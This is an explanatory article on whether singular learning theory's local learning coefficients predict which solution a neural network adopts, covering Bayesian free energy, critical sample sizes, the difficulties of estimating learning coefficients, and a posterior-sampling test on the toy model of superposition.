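# Do learning coefficients predict which solution a neural network adopts? Tests in toy models

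## What the Bayesian theory predicts about competing solutions

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that describes how Bayesian inference behaves in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built much of the theory with tools from algebraic geometry, and reviewed two decades of results in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022). In the 2020s other researchers, some working on AI safety, began to apply it to deep learning.

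A network can often fit its training data in more than one way. For example, a network that learns sums may memorize the answers it has seen, or find a procedure that also works for new sums. The theory gives a formula for how a Bayesian learner divides its belief between such solutions. The formula describes each solution mainly by its loss, which measures how badly it fits the data, and its local learning coefficient (LLC), a geometric measure of complexity.

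Engineers, however, train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian inference. SGD adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on one small random batch of data at a time. No theorem guarantees that it arrives at the solution a Bayesian learner would favour. Since 2023, researchers have compared SGD with the Bayesian predictions in networks small enough to calculate or estimate both the loss and the learning coefficient. The test cases are a small compression network (the "toy model of superposition"), modular addition, linear regression from examples in the prompt, bracket matching, and an agent in a gridworld.

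The comparison matters for safety because networks that do equally well in training can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for wanting to know what governs the structure that forms inside a network.

### Many parameters, one function

A network is a function f(x, w) of an input x and a list w of d adjustable numbers, its parameters. We can treat it as a statistical model by reading its output as a probability distribution over answers. The loss L(w) is then the average negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over examples. For a network that predicts numbers with Gaussian noise, this is the squared error up to a scale factor and a constant.

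Different values of w can give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. A simpler case is f(x) = a·b·x, which has two weights in series. Every pair with ab = 1 computes f(x) = x, so the parameters for that function form a curve. The zero function needs a = 0 or b = 0, which gives two lines that cross at the origin. From the origin, the weights can move along either line without changing the function.

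Points like this are degenerate, meaning the parameters can move away from them in many directions with little or no change in loss. Classical statistics assumes a single best parameter, with the loss curving upward in every direction around it. Statisticians call models that meet this assumption regular and all others singular. As data accumulates, the posterior (the probability distribution over parameters after updating on the data) narrows around one point in a regular model, but in a singular model it can also jump from one region to another.

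A "solution" here means a region of parameter space whose networks compute roughly the same function. The theory requires a measure of how much of that space a solution takes up.

### The local learning coefficient

Take a parameter w* that has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and draw a small ball around it. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of all parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows the law

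V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a whole number, at least 1. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call λ the local learning coefficient of w* and m its local multiplicity. They adapted both from Watanabe, whose own learning coefficient describes the whole parameter space. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so w* is more degenerate and, in this theory's sense, simpler.

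For example, the loss L = w² is below ε when |w| is below √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. For L = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2. The flatter minimum's interval is ten times as long, and this ratio grows as ε shrinks.

The third loss is w₁²w₂², which is the squared error of the two-weight network above when the correct output is always zero and the inputs have a mean square of one. On the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, the parameters within tolerance form a cross around the two axes, with area 4√ε + 2√ε·(−log ε). The logarithmic term dominates as ε goes to zero, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The exponent is the same as for w². The crossing of the two lines affects only the multiplicity, which adds a factor of −log ε to the volume.

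When a loss is a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁)·w₂^(2k₂) and so on, the LLC is the smallest of the values 1/(2kⱼ), and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain it. Few losses have this form, but Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can bring any analytic loss (one that equals its own power series) into it, piece by piece. The change of coordinates stretches volumes by a factor with its own powers hⱼ. With this factor included, the LLC is the smallest of (hⱼ+1)/(2kⱼ). Suitable coordinates are hard to find by hand, so exact values are known for only a few families of models, and most experiments rely on estimates from sampling.

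In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 at every minimum, so it doesn't distinguish between minima. In the mildest singular case, the loss is completely flat in some directions and quadratic in the rest, and λ is half the number of quadratic directions. This is why people describe 2λ as an effective number of parameters. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify the parameters each time the error is halved, once the error is small. Watanabe shows that after n data points, a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n, where λ is the coefficient for the whole parameter space.

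Unlike older measures of flatness based on curvature, the LLC does not change when one rewrites the parameters through a smooth, reversible change of variables. It does depend on the architecture. To make this plain, Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one parameter between 0 and 1,

f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

with f₁ a simple function such as the identity and f₂ a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, with an LLC of 1/2. It computes f₂ at w = 0, where the eighth power makes the loss extremely flat, and the LLC there is 1/16. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler of the two. They offered the example partly in response to a critic, Joar Skalse, who had objected that a bias towards low LLC cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. They agreed. "Simple" in what follows always means simple for a given network to implement, and whether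 that matches simplicity in any everyday sense is a separate question.

### Free energy and the critical sample size

Bayes' rule weights each parameter by its prior probability times e^(−n·loss), where n is the number of data points. Adding up these weights over a region gives the region's posterior weight. The region's free energy is minus the logarithm of this total, so lower free energy means higher posterior weight.

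A rough argument gives its form. Within the region around w*, the factor e^(−n·loss) stays close to its maximum wherever the excess loss is below about 1/n, and drops off quickly elsewhere. The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times the volume V(1/n). Put ε = 1/n into the volume law and take minus the logarithm:

free energy ≈ n·L(w*) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + constant

Watanabe proves this properly, including the effect of random variation in the data, which adds a random term that stays bounded as n grows. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n. (All logarithms here are natural.)

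Watanabe originally used such formulas to choose between models. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) applies the same comparison to regions within one model, which is called internal model selection. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior.

Now take two solutions: u, which is simple but less accurate, and v, which is accurate but more complex. Write Δloss for the amount by which the loss of u exceeds that of v, and Δλ for the amount by which the LLC of v exceeds that of u. Both are positive. Subtract the free energies and drop the lower-order terms, and the log-odds in favour of u are

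log [weight of u / weight of v] ≈ Δλ·log n − Δloss·n

The odds are even when

n / log n = Δλ / Δloss

The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. Below it most of the posterior sits on u, above it on v. The move from one to the other is a Bayesian transition. (The equation also has a root close to n = 1, but the formula is an approximation for large n and has nothing to offer there.)

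If the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 5, then n / log n has to equal 500, so n is slightly less than 4,200.

| Data points n | Loss term, 0.01·n | Complexity term, 5·log n | Log-odds for the simpler solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 23.0 | +22.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | +24.5 |
| 4,168 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | −53.9 |

At 1,000 data points, the odds favour the simpler solution by more than forty billion to one, even though it fits the data worse. The odds later reverse over a narrow range, from ten to one in favour of the simpler solution at about 3,900 data points to ten to one against it at about 4,430. Halving the loss gap to 0.005, or doubling the LLC gap to 10, raises the critical sample size to about 9,100.

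When there are more than two solutions, the posterior may never favor some of them. Ignoring lower-order terms, it favors whichever solution minimizes loss + λ·(log n)/n at sample size n, where λ is the solution's LLC. If we plot each solution's loss against its LLC, only solutions on the lower convex hull can be favored at any n. Suppose one solution has an LLC of 5 and a loss of 0.10, and another has an LLC of 15 and a loss of 0.08. A third with an LLC of 10 is favored at some sample size only if its loss is below 0.09. Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for a sequence of transitions, which is that each further unit of LLC must reduce loss by less than the one before.

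### Unequal losses and equal losses

In the example above, the two solutions have unequal losses. As data accumulate, the posterior moves from the simpler, less accurate solution to the more complex, more accurate one. It never moves back, as long as the two leading terms determine which solution has the higher posterior probability. If one solution has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, there is no trade-off and therefore no transition.

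When two solutions have the same loss, the loss term cancels and only Δλ·log n remains. To leading order, the solution with the lower LLC then has the advantage at every n, and its odds are n to the power Δλ, which grow with more data. With an LLC gap of 5 and 100 data points, the odds are ten billion to one.

The equal-loss case matters for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on test data for a long time, and then suddenly does well. If the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, training ends in the solution that the theory favours. But the leading-order formula predicts no transition, because the generalizing solution has the lower free energy for any amount of data. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off between loss and complexity does not cover transitions that reduce complexity, and suggest that the lower-order terms might account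 for them. For example, suppose the simpler solution has a constant penalty of 30 on its free energy, because the constant c in its volume law is tiny. If its LLC is lower by 5, its free energy is higher until 5·log n reaches 30, at about 400 data points, and lower after that. A Bayesian transition towards the simpler solution is therefore possible, but it cannot be predicted from the LLC alone.

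A memorizing network has low loss on the examples it has stored and high loss on everything else, so it matches the generalizing network in training loss but not in population loss, the average over all possible data. The formal definition of the LLC uses the population loss. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, handle this by studying the landscape of the training loss for a fixed data set. That modelling choice seems reasonable to me, but it means the experiment doesn't exactly match the theorem's setting.

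### What the formula leaves open

The constant terms are the least understood. Chen and colleagues assume they come mainly from the prior. In the transitions they analyse, the constants have roughly a tenth of the effect of the LLC gap, which is still enough to move a critical sample size noticeably. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 adds half the squared length of w* to the free energy, which disfavours solutions with large weights. If the accurate solution in the example above has a squared length 10 greater than its competitor's, the switch moves from about 4,170 to about 4,730 data points.

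An ordinary prior, positive at w*, does not change the learning coefficient λ. But Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at singularities and raises λ to at least d/2, so degenerate solutions lose their advantage under it.

The formula is also an approximation for large n, while a transition happens at some particular n. Chen and colleagues say that theory may not settle whether the approximation holds in a given range, and they leave the question to experiment. Chance also affects when the switch happens, because the formula uses the loss on the actual sample. If the gap in loss between the two solutions varies from one data point to the next with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total gap over 4,168 data points has a standard deviation of about 6.5, enough to move the switch by several hundred data points in either direction.

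The proof needs technical conditions that real networks may not meet. The loss has to be analytic, which can fail in networks with ReLU units because they put kinks in the function (they output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through). A condition called relatively finite variance limits how much the loss can fluctuate between data points near the best parameters. It holds automatically if some setting of the network reproduces the true distribution exactly, as in many toy models. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. Finally, w* must have the lowest loss in its region, so the volume law does not apply as it stands near saddle points, where some directions still lead downhill and training often slows down.

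The largest gap is that n in the formula counts data points, while training usually increases the number of steps on a fixed data set. The theorem doesn't connect training transitions, in which SGD moves from one solution to another, to Bayesian transitions. Cullen and colleagues explicitly decline to equate sample size with training time, and they separate the question of which solution the posterior favours from the question of when SGD moves. Carroll and colleagues use the formula as a qualitative guide to training, on the hypothesis that some unknown principle gives loss and LLC a similar role there. Some theories treat noisy SGD as approximate sampling from a posterior, which would narrow the gap, but they require additional assumptions.

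The posterior can concentrate on a different solution from the one SGD reaches. The posterior at 5,000 data points depends only on how much weight each region has, not on the distance between regions. SGD has to move through parameter space, so if a high ridge of loss separates two solutions, the posterior can switch between them while a network in training stays where it is.

### What would count as a test

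*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) says the usual approach in this field is to model the optimizer's path as an idealized Bayesian learning process, use singular learning theory to make predictions about that process, and check them in networks trained the ordinary way. Several quite different experiments fit this description, and success in one does not imply success in the others.

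The theory's prediction about the posterior can be tested without SGD. The experimenter finds the loss and LLC of each solution, ideally by calculation, and uses them to work out the critical sample size at which the posterior should switch from one solution to the other. The experimenter then samples from the posterior at a range of values of n and counts how many samples fall in each region. If the switch happens at a very different n, or in the opposite direction, the formula has failed for that system. If it happens as predicted, the approximation is good enough at realistic n, but the result is not yet evidence about training.

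To test predictions about the training path, researchers record which solutions SGD passes through and compare their losses and LLCs. Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that each training transition corresponds to a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. If the two losses differ, the loss should fall and the LLC should rise at each transition. A transition in which both fall would count against the hypothesis, unless the constant terms can account for it. The hypothesis doesn't require SGD to make every Bayesian transition, so a missing one wouldn't count against it.

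Falling loss together with rising complexity is fairly weak evidence for the Bayesian theory on its own. SGD reduces loss by design, and other theories of learning, such as those for deep linear networks, also predict that complexity grows during training. Predictions about the order in which solutions appear, or about which ones training skips, would be harder to get right by chance.

To test predictions about the final solution, the experimenter changes something that shifts the loss gap or the LLC gap, such as the variety of tasks in the data, and trains many networks at each setting. The share of networks that end in each solution should shift in the predicted direction. The test is cleanest when the solutions have equal loss, because a difference in fit then cannot explain the outcome. But the stopping point is arbitrary, so a network that has not reached the predicted solution may contradict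 the prediction or may only have needed more steps. Distinguishing these cases requires longer runs or an independent account of how fast SGD moves.

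## How the local learning coefficient is estimated, and where estimates fail

All of these tests require LLC values. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact value for any polynomial in two parameters, but even a toy network usually has dozens. Researchers usually use an estimator instead, which Lau and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in 2025. It measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the parameters move a short distance from their trained values. Around a very degenerate solution, most small moves barely raise the loss, so the estimate is low.

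### Sampling around a trained network

The procedure starts at the trained parameter w* and takes thousands of small steps by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step combines a downhill move on the loss, computed from a random batch of data, with a pull back towards w* and some random noise. If all goes well, the positions along the way behave like random draws from the distribution

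p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss over n data points. The experimenter discards the early part of the run, averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at w*, and multiplies by nβ:

estimated LLC = nβ · [ average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*) ], with β = 1/log n

With 10,000 data points, nβ is about 1,086. If the loss is 0.0500 at w* and averages 0.0565 along the run, the estimate is about 7.1. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, so the method works on large networks.

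The sample size n determines how strongly the distribution penalizes extra loss. The inverse temperature β reduces that penalty, so n data points count as only n/log n. The step size ε sets the length of the downhill move and the variance of the noise, which determine how fast the run explores.

The localization strength γ sets how strongly samples are pulled back to w*. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the usual rule for choosing it, which is that the samples should cover the whole local minimum without reaching neighbouring ones. If the pull is too strong, it hides the shape of the loss. For example, a single weight with loss a·w² has an LLC of 1/2 for any positive a, but the formula above gives a·nβ / (2a·nβ + γ). With 10,000 data points and γ = 1, the result is almost exactly 0.5 when a = 1, but only 0.09 when a = 0.0001. At a realistic sample size, the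 estimate for a direction with very slight curvature can therefore be close to 0, the value for a flat direction.

### Why the average recovers λ

The argument uses the volume law. Write t for the excess loss over w*, and take the case where the multiplicity is 1. The volume of parameters with excess loss below t is proportional to t^λ, so the amount of parameter space at excess loss t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The sampler weights each parameter by e^(−nβt). The average excess loss is therefore

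∫ t · t^(λ−1) e^(−nβt) dt / ∫ t^(λ−1) e^(−nβt) dt = λ / (nβ)

and multiplying by nβ leaves λ.

This ignores random variation in the loss from the data. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, included this variation and proved that, over the whole parameter space, the average of n·Lₙ(w) equals n times the loss at the best parameter, plus λ/β, plus a random term of order √(λ/β), plus a bounded remainder. At β = 1, the random term would never become small compared with λ. At β = 1/log n, λ/β grows as log n and the random term only as √(log n). The average then also matches the two leading terms of the free energy.

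The estimate converges slowly. If the network can represent the true distribution exactly, the random part of the error for an LLC of 10 has a standard deviation of up to about 0.85 at 1,000 data points and 0.60 at a million. This part of the error vanishes in some models, including all regular ones.

A smaller, systematic error remains. In *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Imai (2019) identified a constant that lowers the average loss, so an estimate taken at the true parameter is too low by that constant divided by log n. In Imai's one-parameter Gaussian example, the constant is 1/2, the same as λ, so the estimate is about 14% too low at 1,000 data points and 7% too low at a million. In regular models, this error cancels when the estimate is taken at the parameter that best fits the training data, because the starting loss is lower by a matching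 amount. It is less clear whether the error cancels in singular models.

Lau and colleagues replaced Watanabe's bounded parameter space with the soft pull towards w*. They conjecture that the result still equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not worked out those conditions.

### Checks against known values

Watanabe tested his method on reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer. The networks had six inputs, six outputs and between one and six hidden units, and the true function required three hidden units. He generated 100 data sets of 500 points each and used a slower, more traditional sampler than SGLD. He estimated λ by comparing average losses at two temperatures.

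| Hidden units | Half the number of parameters | True coefficient | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

The averages are within 3% of the true values, even where the true value is less than half that of a regular model of the same size. Watanabe attributes the remaining differences to the lower-order terms.

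Lau and colleagues checked the SGLD version on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. These networks can compute only what a single matrix can, but their loss has a complicated, degenerate geometry, and Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for their learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range, both at the true parameters and at parameters that SGD had found.

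This check is imperfect because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all optimal parameters, while Lau and colleagues measured at randomly chosen ones, where the LLC could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by constructing parameters whose exact LLC they could compute. Some were "special" points, the most degenerate optimal parameters a network has, in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Others were "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate, in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is infeasible for larger ones.

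One study compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that use momentum. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But in networks of 10 million parameters, a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at exactly the step sizes where the average error was near zero. The adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run.

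Degeneracy also affected the errors in the estimates. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic points but underestimated at special ones, and increasing the step size mostly caused more runs to fail. The adaptive samplers overestimated at generic points, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. The two momentum samplers did best overall in these small networks, so the adaptive samplers' advantage may depend on scale.

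No theorem explains why these estimates work. Convergence proofs for SGLD generally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails for networks with two or more layers. They also warn that deep linear networks do not show every kind of degeneracy. In these networks, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of optimal parameters, but in general it can be lower.

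### Where estimates go wrong

The derivation assumes that w* is a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training often isn't at one. If the loss still slopes downhill from w*, the sampler can reach parameters with lower loss than its starting point, and the estimate can be negative. A true LLC is always positive, so a negative estimate shows that the method has failed. This matters for studies of training transitions, because the assumption is least likely to hold at a checkpoint halfway between two solutions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the pull towards w* as ad hoc in such cases and proposes a different measure of volume that doesn't need it.

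Estimates can also be negative at true minima. Lau and colleagues report that a run can drift into a neighbouring region with lower loss. A smaller step size or a shorter run makes this less likely but may explore too little. A stronger pull towards the minimum also helps, but it can outweigh the effect of the loss. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) also reports a negative estimate for a single dead unit, a neuron that contributes nothing to the output, and found no setting that gave a usable value.

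Even where the estimate is positive, it depends on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler has not fully spread out and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make it overflow. Lau and colleagues advise running until the loss has stopped rising, and warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. They also recommend calculating how often an exact sampler would have accepted each step, a check borrowed from older sampling methods, and aim for a rate of 90 to 95%. A lower rate means the steps are too large and should shrink, although their written advice has the direction reversed.

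Sampler settings that suit one network may not suit another. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, a search over 25 combinations of settings gave an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network that had grokked. Settings carried over from a network with a different activation function gave 157 ± 57, a spread large enough to make the failure visible. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning, while RMSPropSGLD failed conspicuously if the steps were too large. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a similar adaptive sampler for its language models.

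### Polynomials, low-rank networks and autoencoders

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, ran three controls alongside experiments on the timing of transitions. The controls show what estimates a researcher can get from plain SGLD with modest computing power, here 2,000 steps per estimate.

The simplest control fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 to 500 data points, with inputs limited to one of three intervals (−1 to 1, −0.75 to 0.75, or −0.5 to 0.5). A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so the LLC should be (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower than this on all three intervals, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates. The model stays regular however short the interval is, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. This contradicts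 Lakkapragada's suggestion that limiting the inputs makes the model singular because different polynomials could then agree on the whole interval.

A likelier explanation is that the estimator misses directions in which the loss curves very slightly. Between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰ is never larger than 0.001. If the inputs are spread evenly over that range, changing its coefficient by 1 raises the squared error by less than a ten-millionth. With 500 data points and γ = 1, that coefficient adds almost nothing to the estimate when it should add 1/2, and higher powers add even less. Also, 500 points can determine at most 500 combinations of coefficients, so the LLC of the training loss cannot exceed 250, while the theoretical value at degree 1,000 is about 500. If so, the shortfall comes from the estimate at this sample size and is weak evidence against the theory.

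Estimates were much better for low-rank linear networks. These had 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of r units, for 20 values of r from 1 to 100. The theoretical LLC is 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the estimates included the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². The curve has the right shape, but these terms give values 11 to 13% below the theory. At r = 50, for example, they give about 3,290 instead of 3,750.

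The last control used autoencoders, networks that compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The narrow layer had r units, and the data varied in r dimensions. The estimates increased almost perfectly linearly with r (R² = 0.998). No theoretical value exists for comparison, and the number of parameters also grows linearly with r, so this result does not show that the estimator measures anything beyond the number of parameters.

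### Getting the order right and getting the value right

Many purposes require only knowing which of two networks has the higher LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often each sampler put a pair of networks in the correct order. The adaptive samplers again did best in the larger networks, and they ordered networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. Lau and colleagues rely on ordering for ResNet18, an image classifier whose true LLC is unknown. They kept the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison and found lower estimates in networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. This suggests that the way SGD is run affects the LLC of the solution it reaches.

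Knowing which of two LLCs is larger is enough to test whether the LLC rises or falls at a training transition. Predicting a critical sample size also requires the size of the gap between them, which is harder to estimate than either value. If two solutions have LLCs of 100 and 105 and each estimate has an independent error of 5%, the gap of 5 has an error of about 7. Errors in the same direction distort the prediction less. In the earlier example with a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 5, estimates that were all 12% too low would move the predicted switch from about 4,170 data points to about 3,600. Plain SGLD, however, tends to give estimates that are too low only at the most degenerate points. This would exaggerate the gap between a very degenerate solution and an ordinary one, so the predicted switch would come too late. For the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues derived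 the LLCs of several solutions mathematically, which allows a test of the posterior without these errors.

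## Superposition, 2023: the posterior switches solutions as predicted

Chen and colleagues tested the posterior on the toy model of superposition, a network with 18 parameters. Interpretability researchers introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The model suits this test because its main solutions are simple geometric figures, and the losses and LLCs of three of them are known exactly.

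### Six features in two dimensions

The network is an autoencoder. It compresses c numbers into r numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original c:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In the main experiment, c = 6 and r = 2, so the matrix W has 12 weights and b has 6 biases. Column Wᵢ represents feature i and has two entries, so we can draw it as an arrow in the plane.

In each input, one of the six features, chosen at random, is active. It has a value x between 0 and 1, and the rest are zero. The loss is the squared error, summed over the six outputs and averaged over inputs.

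When feature i has the value x, output j is ReLU(x·(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bⱼ). Ideally, output i equals x and the other five are zero. The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive only when the two arrows are less than 90° apart. At 90° or more, if the bias is zero or negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so the two features do not interfere.

At most four arrows fit in a plane with every pair at least 90° apart. A network with four perpendicular arrows of length 1 and zero biases therefore reconstructs four features perfectly, and can output zero for the other two. When an ignored feature is active, the squared error is x², which averages 1/3. One of the two ignored features is active a third of the time, so the loss is 1/9, or about 0.111.

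Representing a fifth feature causes interference, because five evenly spaced arrows are 72° apart and each feature slightly activates its neighbours' outputs. A negative bias suppresses most of this interference but also lowers the correct output, so the arrows are longer to compensate. The best five-arrow arrangement has arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. With six arrows, the angle is 60°, the length is 1.32 and the bias is −0.62. If a feature in the six-arrow arrangement has the value 1, its own output is 1.13 and each neighbour's is 0.25. If the feature's value is below about 0.35, all six outputs are zero.

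### Why the solutions are polygons

The tips of the arrows form a regular polygon, and Chen and colleagues call an arrangement with k corners a k-gon. They proved that k-gons are critical points, where the loss has zero slope in every direction. Each arrow has a neighbour at the same angle on either side, so by symmetry the effects of turning it towards one or the other cancel. That leaves two equations in two unknowns, the shared length and the shared bias.

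The equations have a suitable solution for five, six, seven and eight sides. Chen and colleagues checked every number of sides from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four and found no suitable solution. A polygon that is critical on its own stays critical in a larger network if the added arrows have zero length and negative biases.

The labels + and − describe biases. A plus marks an ignored feature with a positive bias. Such a feature has a zero-length arrow, so the network always outputs its bias, z. Compared with always outputting zero, this changes the loss by z² − z/6, because the feature is active in one input out of six and averages 1/2 when active. The best choice is z = 1/12, which lowers the loss by 1/144, or 0.0069. The 5⁺-gon is a pentagon whose sixth feature has this constant output.

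A minus marks a polygon corner whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. Chen and colleagues saw such corners only in 4-gons. With up to two pluses and four minuses, there are 15 kinds of 4-gon. Adding the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon gives a list of 18 solutions, which they do not claim is complete.

### Counting the free directions

The three solutions with exact values are these:

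| Solution | LLC | Loss | Half the squared length of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

The 5-gon reconstructs five features well, with an average error of about 0.016 each, but has an error of 0.333 whenever the sixth is active. The 6-gon has an error of about 0.048 on every feature. Its average error is lower than the 5-gon's, although it does worse on five of the six features.

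Near each of these solutions, the loss is flat in some directions and quadratic in the rest, so the LLC is half the number of quadratic directions. In the 6-gon, the only flat direction comes from rotating the whole figure, which changes no angle or length. The other 17 of the 18 directions are quadratic, so the LLC is 8.5.

The 5-gon has three more flat directions than the 6-gon. As long as its sixth arrow stays short and the sixth bias stays sufficiently negative, the sixth output remains zero and the arrow doesn't affect the other outputs. The arrow's two coordinates and the bias can therefore vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 quadratic directions and an LLC of 7. In the 6-gon, these three parameters need precise values, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC, which accounts for the whole difference of 3/2.

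The 5⁺-gon has the same LLC as the 6-gon, 8.5, because the loss fixes its sixth bias at 1/12 and its sixth arrow at zero length. It reduces the loss much less than the 6-gon does.

The 4-gons are harder to analyse because the loss has zero slope there but its curvature depends on the direction of approach. For the standard 4-gon at c = 4, Chen and colleagues found learning coefficients of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, depending on the direction. They had no theoretical values for the 4-gons at c = 6, so they used estimates.

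### Where the switch should happen

Between the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the loss gap is 0.06874 − 0.04819 = 0.02055 and the LLC gap is 1.5. The leading terms of the free energy are equal when

n / log n = 1.5 / 0.02055 ≈ 73.0

We can solve this by repeated substitution. A guess of n = 500 has a logarithm of 6.21, which gives 73.0 × 6.21 ≈ 454. The logarithm of 454 is 6.12, which gives about 447, and further rounds settle at about 445.

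Chen and colleagues then add the penalty from their prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so its penalty, half its squared length, is higher by 6.378 − 3.624 = 2.754. The equation becomes

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.754

and its solution is n = 601. The constant is nearly 30% as large as the complexity term here, and it moves the prediction by more than 150 data points.

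By the same calculation, the 5⁺-gon should never hold most of the posterior, because it overtakes the 5-gon only at about 1,600 data points, when the 6-gon is already far ahead of both.

These calculations multiply n by the full squared error. That is correct if the likelihood is proportional to exp(−squared error), which means Gaussian noise with variance 1/2 on each output. With the more common variance of 1, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error, so the effective loss gap is 0.01028. The factor matters a good deal:

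| Critical sample size | Full squared error | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Leading terms only | 445 | 1,010 |
| With the prior constant | 601 | 1,317 |

The published prediction is 601.

### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes to find where it switches solutions. They used the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), which follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves through parameter space. Unlike the sampler in the LLC estimator, NUTS isn't pulled towards a chosen solution, so it explores the whole space.

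They generated ten data sets at each n. For each data set they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 samples. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive biases.

This sorting can misclassify samples, since a sample may have five corners without being close to the 5-gon. To check for this, the researchers plotted the samples, ignoring rotations and the order of the features, so that similar arrangements formed clusters. They then inspected samples from each cluster. Above n = 400, the samples were close to known solutions, and few were unclassifiable.

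The 5-gon held the largest share of the posterior up to about 600 data points, and the 6-gon overtook it between 600 and 700. At 1,000 data points the 6-gon dominated, followed by the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon. The switch was in the predicted direction and happened close to the predicted number of data points. The 5⁺-gon never dominated.

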